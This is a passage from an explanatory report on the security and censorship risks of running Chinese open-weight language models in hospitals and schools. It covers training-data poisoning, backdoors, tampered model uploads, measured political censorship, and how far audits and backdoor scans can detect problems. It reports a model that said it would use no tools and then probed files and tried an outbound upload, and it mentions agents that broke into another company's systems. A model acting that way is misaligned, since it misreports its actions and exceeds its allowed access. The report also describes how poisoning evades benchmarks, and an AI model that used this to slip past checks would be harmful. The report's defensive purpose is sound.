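The measurements therefore concern American data. Nobody outside Alibaba can run the same calculation for Qwen, because the company does not publish its training data, but there is no reason to think that a spammer's comments reach only one country's models. A hospital that chooses Llama or Olmo over Qwen would still have this problem. It could at least search Olmo's training data, but it would need to know what to look for, because the poison in the most successful version of Hu and colleagues' experiment read like ordinary technical prose. Publishing the data also lets attackers practise getting poisoned text past the filters.

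Graf and colleagues then trained small models on poisoned comments that favoured one company over a rival, including Pfizer over Moderna. The untuned models clearly picked up the preference. Most of it faded after clean instruction training, and it faded more in larger models. Those with 709 million parameters or more kept under 15% of the effect. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that their backdoor got stronger as models grew. The most likely explanation is that one team planted a product preference and the other a response to a secret trigger. Clean training examples often compare products but almost never contain a secret trigger, so they don't correct the model's response to one.

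Poisoned data is a greater concern for health systems that work in smaller languages. There is less text in Welsh or Icelandic than in English, so the same number of planted pages makes up a larger share of a model's training data on a topic such as vaccination in those languages.

### False medical claims without a trigger

For a hospital, a model that has learned a falsehood about a drug may be worse than one with a backdoor trigger, because it gives the same wrong answer to every doctor who asks, and no attacker has to do anything further.

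In a January 2025 paper in Nature Medicine, Daniel Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular public collection of training text, by replacing a small part of it with AI-written medical misinformation. NYU Langone, where the senior researcher, Eric Oermann, is a neurosurgeon, reported that corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of harmful answers. Standard medical benchmarks failed to identify the poisoned models, so a hospital that chose a model by its benchmark scores would have had no warning.

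In a training set of ten trillion tokens, 0.001% is still 100 million tokens, or about 100,000 articles of a thousand tokens each. Souly and colleagues' finding that a fixed number of documents is enough may not apply to false medical claims, because their trigger phrase appeared nowhere else in the data, whereas a great deal of accurate writing would contradict a false claim about measles vaccine. Less writing would contradict a false claim about a rare disease or a new drug, and doctors are also less likely to know the right answer.

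Alber and colleagues also tested a defence, a program that extracts the medical claims from a model's answer and checks them against a knowledge graph, which is a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. In a simulation it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. The program runs on ordinary computers and works regardless of which model wrote the answer, so a hospital could use it with a Chinese, American or home-made model. A hospital would also want to know how often it flags correct advice, since doctors soon learn to ignore a tool that does so. Because the program looks for false statements, it could miss a harmful omission, such as a discharge summary that is accurate except that it leaves out a penicillin allergy.

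Asking a model directly about a fact may not reveal much about how poisoned data has affected it either. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, on false statements about capital cities. The models then preferred the false capital on at least 95.8% of direct questions. They also had the models play a guessing game in which a fixed rule turned yes-or-no answers into a choice of city. In the game, the false capital was chosen only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. Models trained on less of the false material sometimes got a capital right when asked directly but still gave answers in the game that led to the wrong city.

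Tian and Rizoiu's second experiment is closer to what a school or public health department might see. They trained a Qwen model on Facebook posts claiming that Australian police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the 2019–20 bushfires. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. These claims often left out the false number, so a pupil could be misled about the fires by an answer with no checkable error in its figures.

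### Altered copies and adapted models

A model is easiest to tamper with after its release. An attacker can then take the finished model, alter it with little computing power and upload the result under any name.

In a 2023 demonstration, the French company Mithril Security edited an American open model to give the wrong name for the first man on the moon. It called the copy PoisonGPT and put it on Hugging Face under an account name one letter away from the real developer's. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes a similar edit to medical knowledge. By changing 1.1% of a model's weights, the researchers inserted false biomedical facts while the model's performance on other biomedical tasks held up. They confirmed the effect on 1,025 facts.

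Fine-tuning gives attackers more opportunities to corrupt a model. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, published in Nature Communications in October 2025, found both open and proprietary models vulnerable in disease prevention, diagnosis and treatment. In an earlier version of the work, *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, poisoned models recommended vaccines less often, suggested dangerous drug combinations and ordered unnecessary scans, but their scores on medical benchmarks did not change. Older and simpler clinical software is also vulnerable. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors in four models that predict which hospital patients will die, where a wrong prediction could delay urgent care.

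Someone outside the supplier can poison the fine-tuning data. For example, a small company building a medical tutor may download sample questions and answers that somebody else wrote. Mixing in more good data does not reliably fix the problem. *Homeopathic Learning*, a paper from November 2026, reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can even strengthen its effect.

Checking the digital fingerprint rules out tampering with an official release, but an adapted model has no official version to compare it with. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that open-weight models often pass through many parties in several countries, so any one party could introduce a backdoor and it would be hard to work out afterwards who was responsible.

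### The public record on Chinese models

As of early December 2026, no one has publicly demonstrated a deliberate, state-directed backdoor in any released Chinese open-weight model. According to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), Viola Zhou reported in Rest of World in August that no one had ever documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model, although American officials give backdoors as a reason for restrictions. Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* reports that HiddenLayer's forensic study of DeepSeek-R1 found no sign of a country-specific backdoor. A researcher at the security company Origin looked for evidence that any government supplies its AI companies with a ready-made backdoor and found none.

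Fedasiuk argues that the danger is more than theoretical, citing 352,000 suspicious files that Protect AI had identified on Hugging Face by April 2025. Those files belonged to 51,700 models from many different uploaders. Such scans mostly look for code that could run when someone opens a file, so the count is weak evidence of hidden behaviour in weights and no evidence of Chinese government involvement.

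The closest thing to a real case came in October 2026, when Cohere, a Canadian AI company, was testing Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a task that asked for a rule to detect malware downloads. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), the model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, read the machine's network settings and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet access.

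The details of this incident do not fit a backdoor well, although many people took it for the one they had been expecting. The string was a placeholder with no value to a spy. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model produced a normal rule, so the prompt was not a reliable trigger. *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), by the security company Check Point, describes replaying the moment 64 times. The destinations varied, according to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026), whereas a planted backdoor would more plausibly use one address that its owner controls. Outside researchers thought a training quirk was more likely than espionage. One guess is that Alibaba's engineers trained the model on tasks that used the company's own cloud. Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach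 Beijing server in test* (2026) notes that Cohere competes with Alibaba.

A hospital should take the incident seriously whatever the cause. Cohere said the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls to the model. A large hospital group whose agents made 50,000 calls a day could therefore see up to one attempt every two days, and any attempt might involve a patient's file. Blocking outgoing connections stops both accidental and malicious uploads.

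Another finding from the same month comes from Hirundo, a company that sells tools for altering models, which asked Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder to write apps for different customers. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports that the apps were 19% more likely to be hackable when the prompt named a US defence contractor instead of a Chinese one. When the customer was a democracy group in Hong Kong, the chance that an app exposed each user's secrets to all the others rose by 28%. Adding a security instruction to the prompt did not help the US contractor, but the gaps disappeared once Hirundo removed what it calls the model's Communist Party alignment. CrowdStrike had earlier found that politically sensitive words made DeepSeek-R1's code less secure.

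The 19% increase could be an unintended side effect of political training. Behaviour that changes with the customer's name does resemble a backdoor, but a saboteur would want a more dependable effect. Hirundo also has a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells a fix. The result is a reason for hospitals to review code that any AI model writes for them, which they ought to do anyway.

### Would a developer take the risk?

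The absence of a known backdoor should reassure a buyer more if existing scrutiny was likely to expose one. For illustration, say a hospital initially sees a 5% chance that a certain model contains a backdoor. Finding nothing lowers that estimate to about 4.5% if the scrutiny so far had a 10% chance of exposing a backdoor, and to about 1% if it had an 80% chance.

The experiments suggest that the chance of detecting a backdoor is fairly low, at least if it is well made. Hu and colleagues' agents showed no sign of a backdoor on any ordinary test, and Alber's poisoned models passed their medical exams. Methods that examine the weights directly also have serious limits. The lack of a known case is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

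The better argument for the developers is that they have a lot to lose if a backdoor is found. Every published copy of the weights remains potential evidence, so a backdoor that goes undetected in 2026 must also escape the tools that rivals and foreign intelligence agencies will have in 2036. Both have strong reasons to look. One proven backdoor could drive away many of Qwen's users, and probably those of other Chinese developers as well.

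A backdoor would also hurt Beijing. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* observes that the government could stop open-weight releases but has chosen not to, and that the releases have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world. The same weights also run inside China, where a foreign agency that discovered the backdoor's trigger could use it.

A backdoor in a hospital's summariser would give an attacker no data unless the hospital had also given the model a way to send data out. There are easier ways to steal medical records. In 2015 hackers took data on nearly 80 million people from the American health insurer Anthem without needing a language model, and US prosecutors later charged members of a group based in China.

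These arguments are weaker in three situations. First, a government preparing for war might want disruption more than records, and would care less about exposure once it had used the backdoor. Second, the risk to Alibaba's sales would not deter an employee working secretly for an intelligence service. Third, exposure may not lead to blame. Zingg and colleagues point out that even if someone finds a backdoor, it is hard to prove that the developer put it there, because an outsider could have poisoned the training data. A developer could give this explanation whether or not it was true.

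A deliberate backdoor in an official release from a large Chinese developer seems unlikely, though nobody can reliably estimate the probability. An anonymous account that uploads an adapted "medical" version of the same model has less to lose if it is caught, because it has no sales to protect and can return under another name. A hospital with limited time for checks would do better to find out who adapted the model, and with what data, than to focus on the nationality of the original developer.

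## Do censorship and state narratives survive in a self-hosted model?

Censorship and state narratives largely survive in a self-hosted model. The evidence for this is much firmer than the evidence for planted backdoors, because researchers have repeatedly measured political censorship in Chinese models, including in weights they ran on their own machines. How much a user encounters depends on the model, the subject and the language of the question. Censored subjects may come up every week in a history tutor but will seldom come up in a tool that summarises clinic letters.

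### Service filters and trained refusals

A developer can restrict a model's answers with a filter, a separate program on its own service that blocks some prompts and replies. It can also train the model to refuse or to give an approved answer. A school that downloads the weights gets the trained restrictions but not the filter.

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found that Kimi K2.6 answered 20 questions about company reports through another host after Moonshot's own service had refused all of them, a clear sign of a filter in the service rather than the model. Eight of the questions concerned Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned liquor company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Another six were about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive, so the filter apparently blocked those by mistake.

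CrowdStrike found refusals that came from the weights. It ran DeepSeek-R1 with no filter and asked it for code on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. The model refused 45% of the time. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in some cases it drafted a detailed plan and then replied that it could not help.

Closely related models can differ a good deal in how much they censor. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. V3 censored about 13% of them. Using only prompts that R1 censors exaggerates the gap, but the result still suggests that much of R1's censorship came from later training rather than from the web text used to train both models.

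### What Chinese rules require of an answer

China's main rules on the subject are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". It prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, among other things.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe how the authorities enforce this. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Companies did this for 238 services in 2024. They must also screen out illegal content and retrain their models to prevent it, and the regulator has audited how models answer political questions. Companies that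 violate these rules can be penalized under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee told providers in a technical document to assemble at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and to check that it refuses at least 95% of them. Providers also need at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some on China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5% of these. A model that refused everything about China would therefore fail. This gives developers a reason to train models to give approved answers as well as to refuse, and a pupil is less likely to notice an approved answer than a refusal.

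The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not directly govern model weights that a hospital in Leeds downloads. But training a separate model for foreign users costs money, and if a developer releases the weights it uses for its Chinese service, those weights retain the effects of their political training.

Some developers also put content rules in their licences. Seth Hays of CEPA points to a Tencent licence that forbids uses that disrespect "the social ethics and moral standards of other countries or regions". He argues that the clause closely follows China's 2022 rules on synthetic media and could cover discussion of Taiwan's status, with any dispute going to a Chinese court. He gives no example of Tencent enforcing it. Many DeepSeek and Qwen releases use standard open licences without such a clause, so a school can avoid the problem by reading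 the licence first.

### CAISI's two sets of scores

The most widely quoted measurement is from CAISI's September 2025 evaluation. DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models did, according to NIST. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 followed misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. V3.1's rate was therefore about twice the American rate in English and at least four times in Chinese.

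In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* gives each model an alignment score, the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points it agrees with when asked about a subject. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and lower in Spanish and Arabic.

The 26% score for Moonshot's Kimi can't be compared directly with V3.1's 12%, because CAISI expanded the test in between. It added questions and more narratives for graders to look for, so V3.1 might have matched or exceeded Kimi's score on the new version. Kimi can only be compared with models tested on the same version, such as DeepSeek's R1-0528, which scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese and higher in English.

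### Refusals, inventions and evasions

Pan and Xu's peer-reviewed study is broader. They asked four Chinese and five non-Chinese models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, events that China had censored on social media, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No other model refused more than 3% of the time. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much larger than the gap between languages within any one model, so Chinese-language training text cannot explain all of it. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also shrank on less sensitive questions.

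Some answers were worse than refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons, and someone who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to doubt it.

Pan and Xu queried the models through APIs, so their figures may include the effects of service filters. Most of the models date from 2023. Pan and Xu also caution that they have not proved that regulation caused the censorship. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the Interim Measures took effect, but its academic origins might also explain the difference.

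*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with a method that a school could copy. It used requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the place names and the word for the government. The Chinese models refused 86% of requests set in China and 24% of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. They often refused even when the petition supported the government, apparently because it would bring people together.

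Counting refusals can also make a model look less censored than it is. In Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' political answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, for example by sending the user to official channels. In English, only 2% did.

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write social media posts based on 50 uncontroversial political facts and 50 well-supported statements critical of China, all in English. The table shows how often some of the models wrote a post that kept the statement intact.

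| Model | Country | Uncontroversial facts | Statements critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 96% | 41% |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | 95% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 91% | 86% |
| Gemma 4 31B | US | 97% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5 | US | 70% | 83% |

GLM-5.2 behaved much like the American models, so a buyer cannot infer censorship on this scale from a developer's nationality.

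Kimi K3's score is partly due to a filter in Moonshot's service, which blocked 55 of the 200 prompts that were critical of China before the model could answer. If Kimi had written a suitable post for all 55, its score would have risen from 24% to about 52%, still far below its 88% on ordinary facts. A self-hosted copy would probably score between 24% and 52%, unless the service also interferes in ways it does not report.

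### A history question in English and Chinese

Suppose a secondary school in Manchester runs Kimi K2 Thinking as a history tutor. Two pupils ask it what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989, one in English and the other, who moved from Chengdu last year, in Chinese.

A good answer would say that the army fired on civilians in Beijing while crushing the 1989 protests and killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, and that the Chinese government has never allowed an open account of what happened. The answer in English will probably include most of this. The answer in Chinese could be a refusal, or a few sentences about the government restoring order that leave out the deaths.

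CAISI's scores give a rough idea of the difference. If each test question had four party talking points attached, a score of 26% would mean about one talking point per answer in Chinese, and 7% would mean one every three or four answers in English. These scores are averages over many subjects, and Tiananmen is among the most heavily censored, so both pupils could get worse answers.

The pupil from Chengdu is also less able to spot the problem. She may have heard little about 1989 at school in China, and she asked in Chinese because she finds English sources hard to read. Pan and Xu similarly argue that users who already know the history learn little from such questions, and that a bad answer misleads those who don't know it.

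A school that tested the tutor only in English would miss this. The school could ask the tutor the same 20 or 30 history questions in every language its pupils use and have a teacher who reads each language check the answers. If the Chinese answers were poor, the school could keep the tutor for mathematics and teach modern China from a textbook.

### A public health question about lockdowns

Medicine has fewer politically sensitive subjects, but pandemic policy is one. Anibal, Bedrick and colleagues asked two DeepSeek models whether China's zero-COVID policy had violated civil liberties (*DeepSeek for healthcare*, 2026). DeepSeek-V3's answer was that such claims were "unfounded". The answer from V3.2-Exp, a later version, was that the measures were justified and reflected "the superiority of the socialist system with Chinese characteristics".

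The researchers then asked the same question about the United States. Both models gave the arguments on each side and discussed how the courts had ruled. The models could evidently weigh public health against civil liberties, but did not do so for China.

For comparison, GPT-5 said that China had violated civil liberties. One of its examples was a woman in Xi'an who miscarried after a hospital refused to admit her under the COVID rules. A health department planning for the next pandemic would want to know about cases like hers, because they show how infection control can stop people from getting urgent care. If the department asked DeepSeek for the lessons of China's lockdowns, the summary might leave out the main one.

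Anibal and colleagues used only a handful of prompts, so their study illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is. Their examples also provide little evidence about clinical work, since a model has no reason to discuss the Communist Party in a discharge summary for a patient with pneumonia. None of these studies found that political training made clinical summaries worse.

### Insecure code after a political word

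Political training can, however, affect non-political work. CrowdStrike gave R1's raw weights 50 coding tasks, with and without irrelevant details about the customer, such as its business or location. R1's answers contained serious security flaws 19% of the time without these details, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is correct but easy to misread, because the difference is about eight percentage points. Each combination of details produced 250 answers, so the Tibet result means 68 flawed answers instead of the expected 48 or so. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations, and the largest gap among that many is probably partly due to luck. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the results, because CrowdStrike found statistically significant effects for several terms,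 including Falun Gong and Uyghurs.

CrowdStrike thinks deliberate sabotage is possible but unlikely. It thinks R1 more likely learned to associate certain groups with something bad during its political training, and that this association then made its code worse. In other experiments, narrow training on one kind of bad behaviour similarly made models behave badly elsewhere. CrowdStrike also used another AI model to grade the code. The grading model agreed with a human grader on about 91% of a sample, so it could have added errors, particularly if the political words influenced it too.

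The practical risk to most hospitals is small, since few of them would mention Tibetans or Uyghurs when asking the model to write software. But a clinic that serves Uyghur refugees might well mention its patients when requesting a booking system, with no reason to suspect that this could make the system easier to hack.

### Can further training remove it?

The best-known attempt to remove the censorship came from Perplexity, an American search company, in February 2025. Human experts identified about 300 subjects that China censors, and Perplexity trained R1 further on some 40,000 prompts on them, paired with factual answers. It released the new model as R1 1776 and reported that the model now answered questions on these subjects and still reasoned as well as before.

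Removing the censorship worked, but not in every form of the model. In a 2025 paper on finding the subjects that models refuse to discuss, Can Rager and colleagues tested the smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. At full precision, it resisted their attempts to bring out censorship, but after quantization, which compresses the model, it again gave refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's position. A school or hospital would need to test the compressed copy it plans to run, because the developer's results may not apply to it.

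*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that other groups have removed R1's refusals by editing or deleting the weights most closely linked to censorship, with little loss on benchmarks. But removing refusals does not supply missing knowledge, so if the developer left most accounts of a protest out of the training data, a retrained model may answer questions about it and still be wrong. Careless editing can also remove refusals that a school wants to keep, such as those about self-harm.

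Most buyers will depend on a supplier to remove a model's political bias. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) cites a study by the China Media Project, a research group, which looked at companies outside China that offered a DeepSeek model. Some tried to remove the model's bias but did not always succeed, and others did not try.

Users can sometimes get round the censorship without retraining the model. Liu and colleagues' automated system reworded requests that Chinese models had refused in English, and the models then complied in 74.5% of cases. This offers teachers little reassurance, since a pupil who gets a bland answer about Xinjiang is unlikely to rephrase the question dozens of times.

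### Do derivative models inherit it?

Some censorship and state narratives clearly do survive. CrowdStrike repeated its coding test on a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and found much the same bias, often more extreme. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that R1's censorship carries over to models trained this way. Wang describes a chatbot for Ugandan languages, fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen-3, that repeated Beijing's narratives about China and softened criticism of Uganda's government.

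A July 2026 study found that a model trained on a Chinese model's answers did not inherit its censorship. CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that V4 Flash responded that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model described "internment-type facilities".

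In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, the company's founder, posting as cgorlla, says his team wrote 152 pairs of questions that matched a Chinese subject with a foreign one, such as the famine of the Great Leap Forward and Stalin's famine in Ukraine. Four AI models scored the answers from 0 to 100. When CTGT ran V4 Flash's weights itself, the model's scores on the core political pairs differed by 45 points between the Chinese and foreign subjects. The models trained on V4 Flash's answers stayed within one point of the American models they started from.

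This is good news for a bank but less relevant to schools. CTGT trained the new model only on finance questions, with nothing sensitive about China, so the training data contained no censored answers for it to copy. The Llama model that CrowdStrike tested was trained on R1's answers across a much wider range of subjects. That probably explains why the results differ, although no one has tested this directly.

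A model might also acquire censorship by training on another model's answers about unrelated subjects. Earlier experiments found that a model can pick up another model's preferences even from lists of numbers, but mainly when both started from the same weights. *Imprinting* (2026), a study of how models respond to harmful requests, reports that training on another model's answers to ordinary science questions can shift behaviour. CTGT's founder thinks political censorship is most likely to carry over when one Chinese model learns from another, and plans to test this with Qwen.

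If a supplier says its tutor is "based on Llama", the school should also ask which model wrote the answers used to train the tutor, and whether those answers covered history or politics.

### Does every model have the same problem?

One objection is that all models reflect their makers' values, and there is plenty of evidence for this. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found ideological differences between models from different regions, and also among American models.

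American models can also pick up Chinese propaganda. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study in Nature, found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The Chinese answer was more favourable 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus, according to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026). This is probably because the text from which these models learned Chinese includes Chinese state media. Even with an American AI tutor, the pupil from Chengdu could therefore get a rosier account in Chinese than her classmate gets in English.

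American models also refuse some criticism of foreign rulers. Osmonbekov describes a test by Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions. Researchers in Australia asked ten models, including one from DeepSeek, for political material about several countries. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for criticism involving countries that restrict political speech and 14% of those involving freer ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but produced all five about Donald Trump. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which a school could host itself, also refused all five about Xi. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, American models refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy.

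The objection is partly right, but legally required censorship is harder to correct than ordinary bias. Ordinary bias comes from a developer's choices and data, and critics can push the developer to change them. If a history teacher shows OpenAI that its model plays down a massacre, OpenAI can legally correct it. Alibaba could not freely make the same correction to the service it offers in China, because Chinese law requires certain omissions that protect the Chinese government.

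American developers also have a reason to please their government, because in July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. But the order covers only those purchases, and a company can still publish a model that criticises the president.

The legal difference matters most when a buyer wants a fault corrected or wants to know whether the next version will have it too. It matters less to a pupil, because a false answer from an American model is just as misleading. A school should therefore ask every model on its shortlist the same history questions. Judging by Quelle and colleagues' test, GLM-5.2 might do better than some of its American rivals in English, but the school would still have to check its answers in Chinese.

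## What can an audit of the weights establish?

An audit can show that a hospital has an unaltered copy of a model and measure how often that copy fails at the hospital's own tasks. It can also catch some backdoors, but it cannot prove that a model has none, and it reveals little about the training data. Even so, an auditor can test a downloaded Chinese model more deeply than most customers can test a closed American one.

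### Three kinds of access

| What an auditor can do | Closed service | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query it | Yes, at the developer's prices and within its rules | Yes, as often as the auditor's computers allow | Yes, as often as the auditor's computers allow |
| Freeze a version | Only while the developer keeps that version available | Yes | Yes |
| Examine its internal activity | Only by special arrangement | Yes | Yes |
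| Retrain it | No, though some developers sell limited fine-tuning | Further training only | From scratch, with enough money, but the weights will not match exactly |
| Trace its training data | No | Only by inference from the model | Yes, as far as the published data is complete |

Freezing a version matters because a test result applies only to the version tested. A self-hosted model stays the same until someone replaces it, whereas a provider can change a model it hosts. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier one, as Casper and colleagues recount. A school that had approved the model in March would have been using a different version by the end of April.

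Access to a model's internal activity helps with some audits more than others. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations. Anyone who runs an open-weight model themselves can record them, while customers of a closed service usually see only the answer. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much this access helps by training small neural networks as auditors and varying the information they received.

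Access to activations was decisive in one task, where the auditor had to tell whether a developer had reported a model's real answer or swapped in its answer to a different question. When the auditor tried to detect lies by four large language models, most of the benefit came from the first internal layer it could see. But more test cases and a larger auditing network helped more than activations did in measuring whether a model treated two groups of people differently. A hospital that wants to know whether a triage tool favours men over women may therefore learn enough from queries alone.

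Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model did not. A hospital with a copy of Qwen would be between these two cases, because it would have the weights but not the training data.

Anyone can examine Qwen's weights without Alibaba's permission, but auditors of a closed model need the developer's cooperation. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public.

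### Why the weights do not reveal the training data

Because every training document shifts the same billions of weights slightly, nothing in the finished file records which text caused which change.

An auditor can try to estimate whether a model was trained on a particular document by using a membership inference attack, which may, for example, measure how confidently the model predicts the document's next words. Zingg and colleagues report that such attacks are generally weak against large general-purpose models, and that having the weights makes them only slightly stronger. They work better on fine-tuned models, so a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own letters and then shares the fine-tuned model could expose some of its patients.

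A fully open model comes with its training data, but an auditor still cannot easily confirm that the published data produced the published weights. With ordinary open-source software, anyone can rebuild the program from its code and check that the result matches the published file bit for bit. Few organisations could afford to repeat the training of a large model, and doing so would give different weights even with the same data, partly because thousands of chips add numbers in slightly different orders.

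Researchers have proposed ways for developers to prove how they trained a model, but none is practical yet for the largest ones. Zingg and colleagues report that one method has worked for models of about a billion parameters, though it places a heavy burden on whoever does the checking. Another method runs the training inside a protected area of a chip, and the chip's manufacturer vouches for what happened there. The buyer then has to trust the manufacturer, so a Chinese hospital using American chips would still have to decide whether to trust a foreign supplier.

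### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a hospital tries a summariser on *n* clinic letters and finds no serious errors. If the true failure rate is *p* and the letters are independent, the chance of *n* clean summaries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This is very close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

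With 3,000 clean summaries, the upper bound on the error rate is about 0.1%. A hospital that summarises 2,000 letters a day could still get two bad summaries a day. One failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%. The hospital would need three million clean summaries to lower the bound to one in a million.

A clinician also has to compare the summaries with the original letters, which takes 150 hours for 3,000 summaries at three minutes each. If the clinician misses half of the serious errors, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors doubles.

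The bound applies only to letters like the ones tested. A clean result on cardiology letters is weak evidence about psychiatric ones, which are longer and may depend on a patient's exact words. The hospital should therefore draw its test letters at random from the work it plans to give the model, and test each department separately if their letters differ much.

A model's answers also vary from one run to the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, with the majority verdict over 20 runs of the same prompt. The two agreed 92.5% of the time, so a school that tried 40 self-harm prompts once each could expect to misjudge about three of them. Using three runs per prompt raised agreement to 95%.

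Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures about 5.5% of the time even at a temperature of zero, where a model should always pick the most likely token. Repeated runs give a better estimate for each prompt, but they do not count as new prompts, so running 1,000 letters three times still tests only 1,000 letters.

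Random testing is a poor way to find a backdoor. If one in ten million prompts contains the trigger, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100,000 random tests is about 1% (1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^100,000). A hospital would need about 30 million tests for a 95% chance, and someone would still have to notice the odd answer.

Even these figures hold only if the trigger turns up by chance. An attacker who plans to put a secret phrase in a referral letter next year can choose one that appears in no existing letter, and testing the model on old letters will then not reveal it, however many are used. A hospital can check for the simplest case, a trigger based on the date, by repeating part of its test with the system clock and the dates in the letters moved forward a few years.

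### Scanning for backdoors

Since random prompts are so unlikely to contain a trigger, researchers have looked for traces that a backdoor leaves inside the model. The largest effort was TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Teams from universities and companies built detectors, and government laboratories tested them on models with and without planted backdoors.

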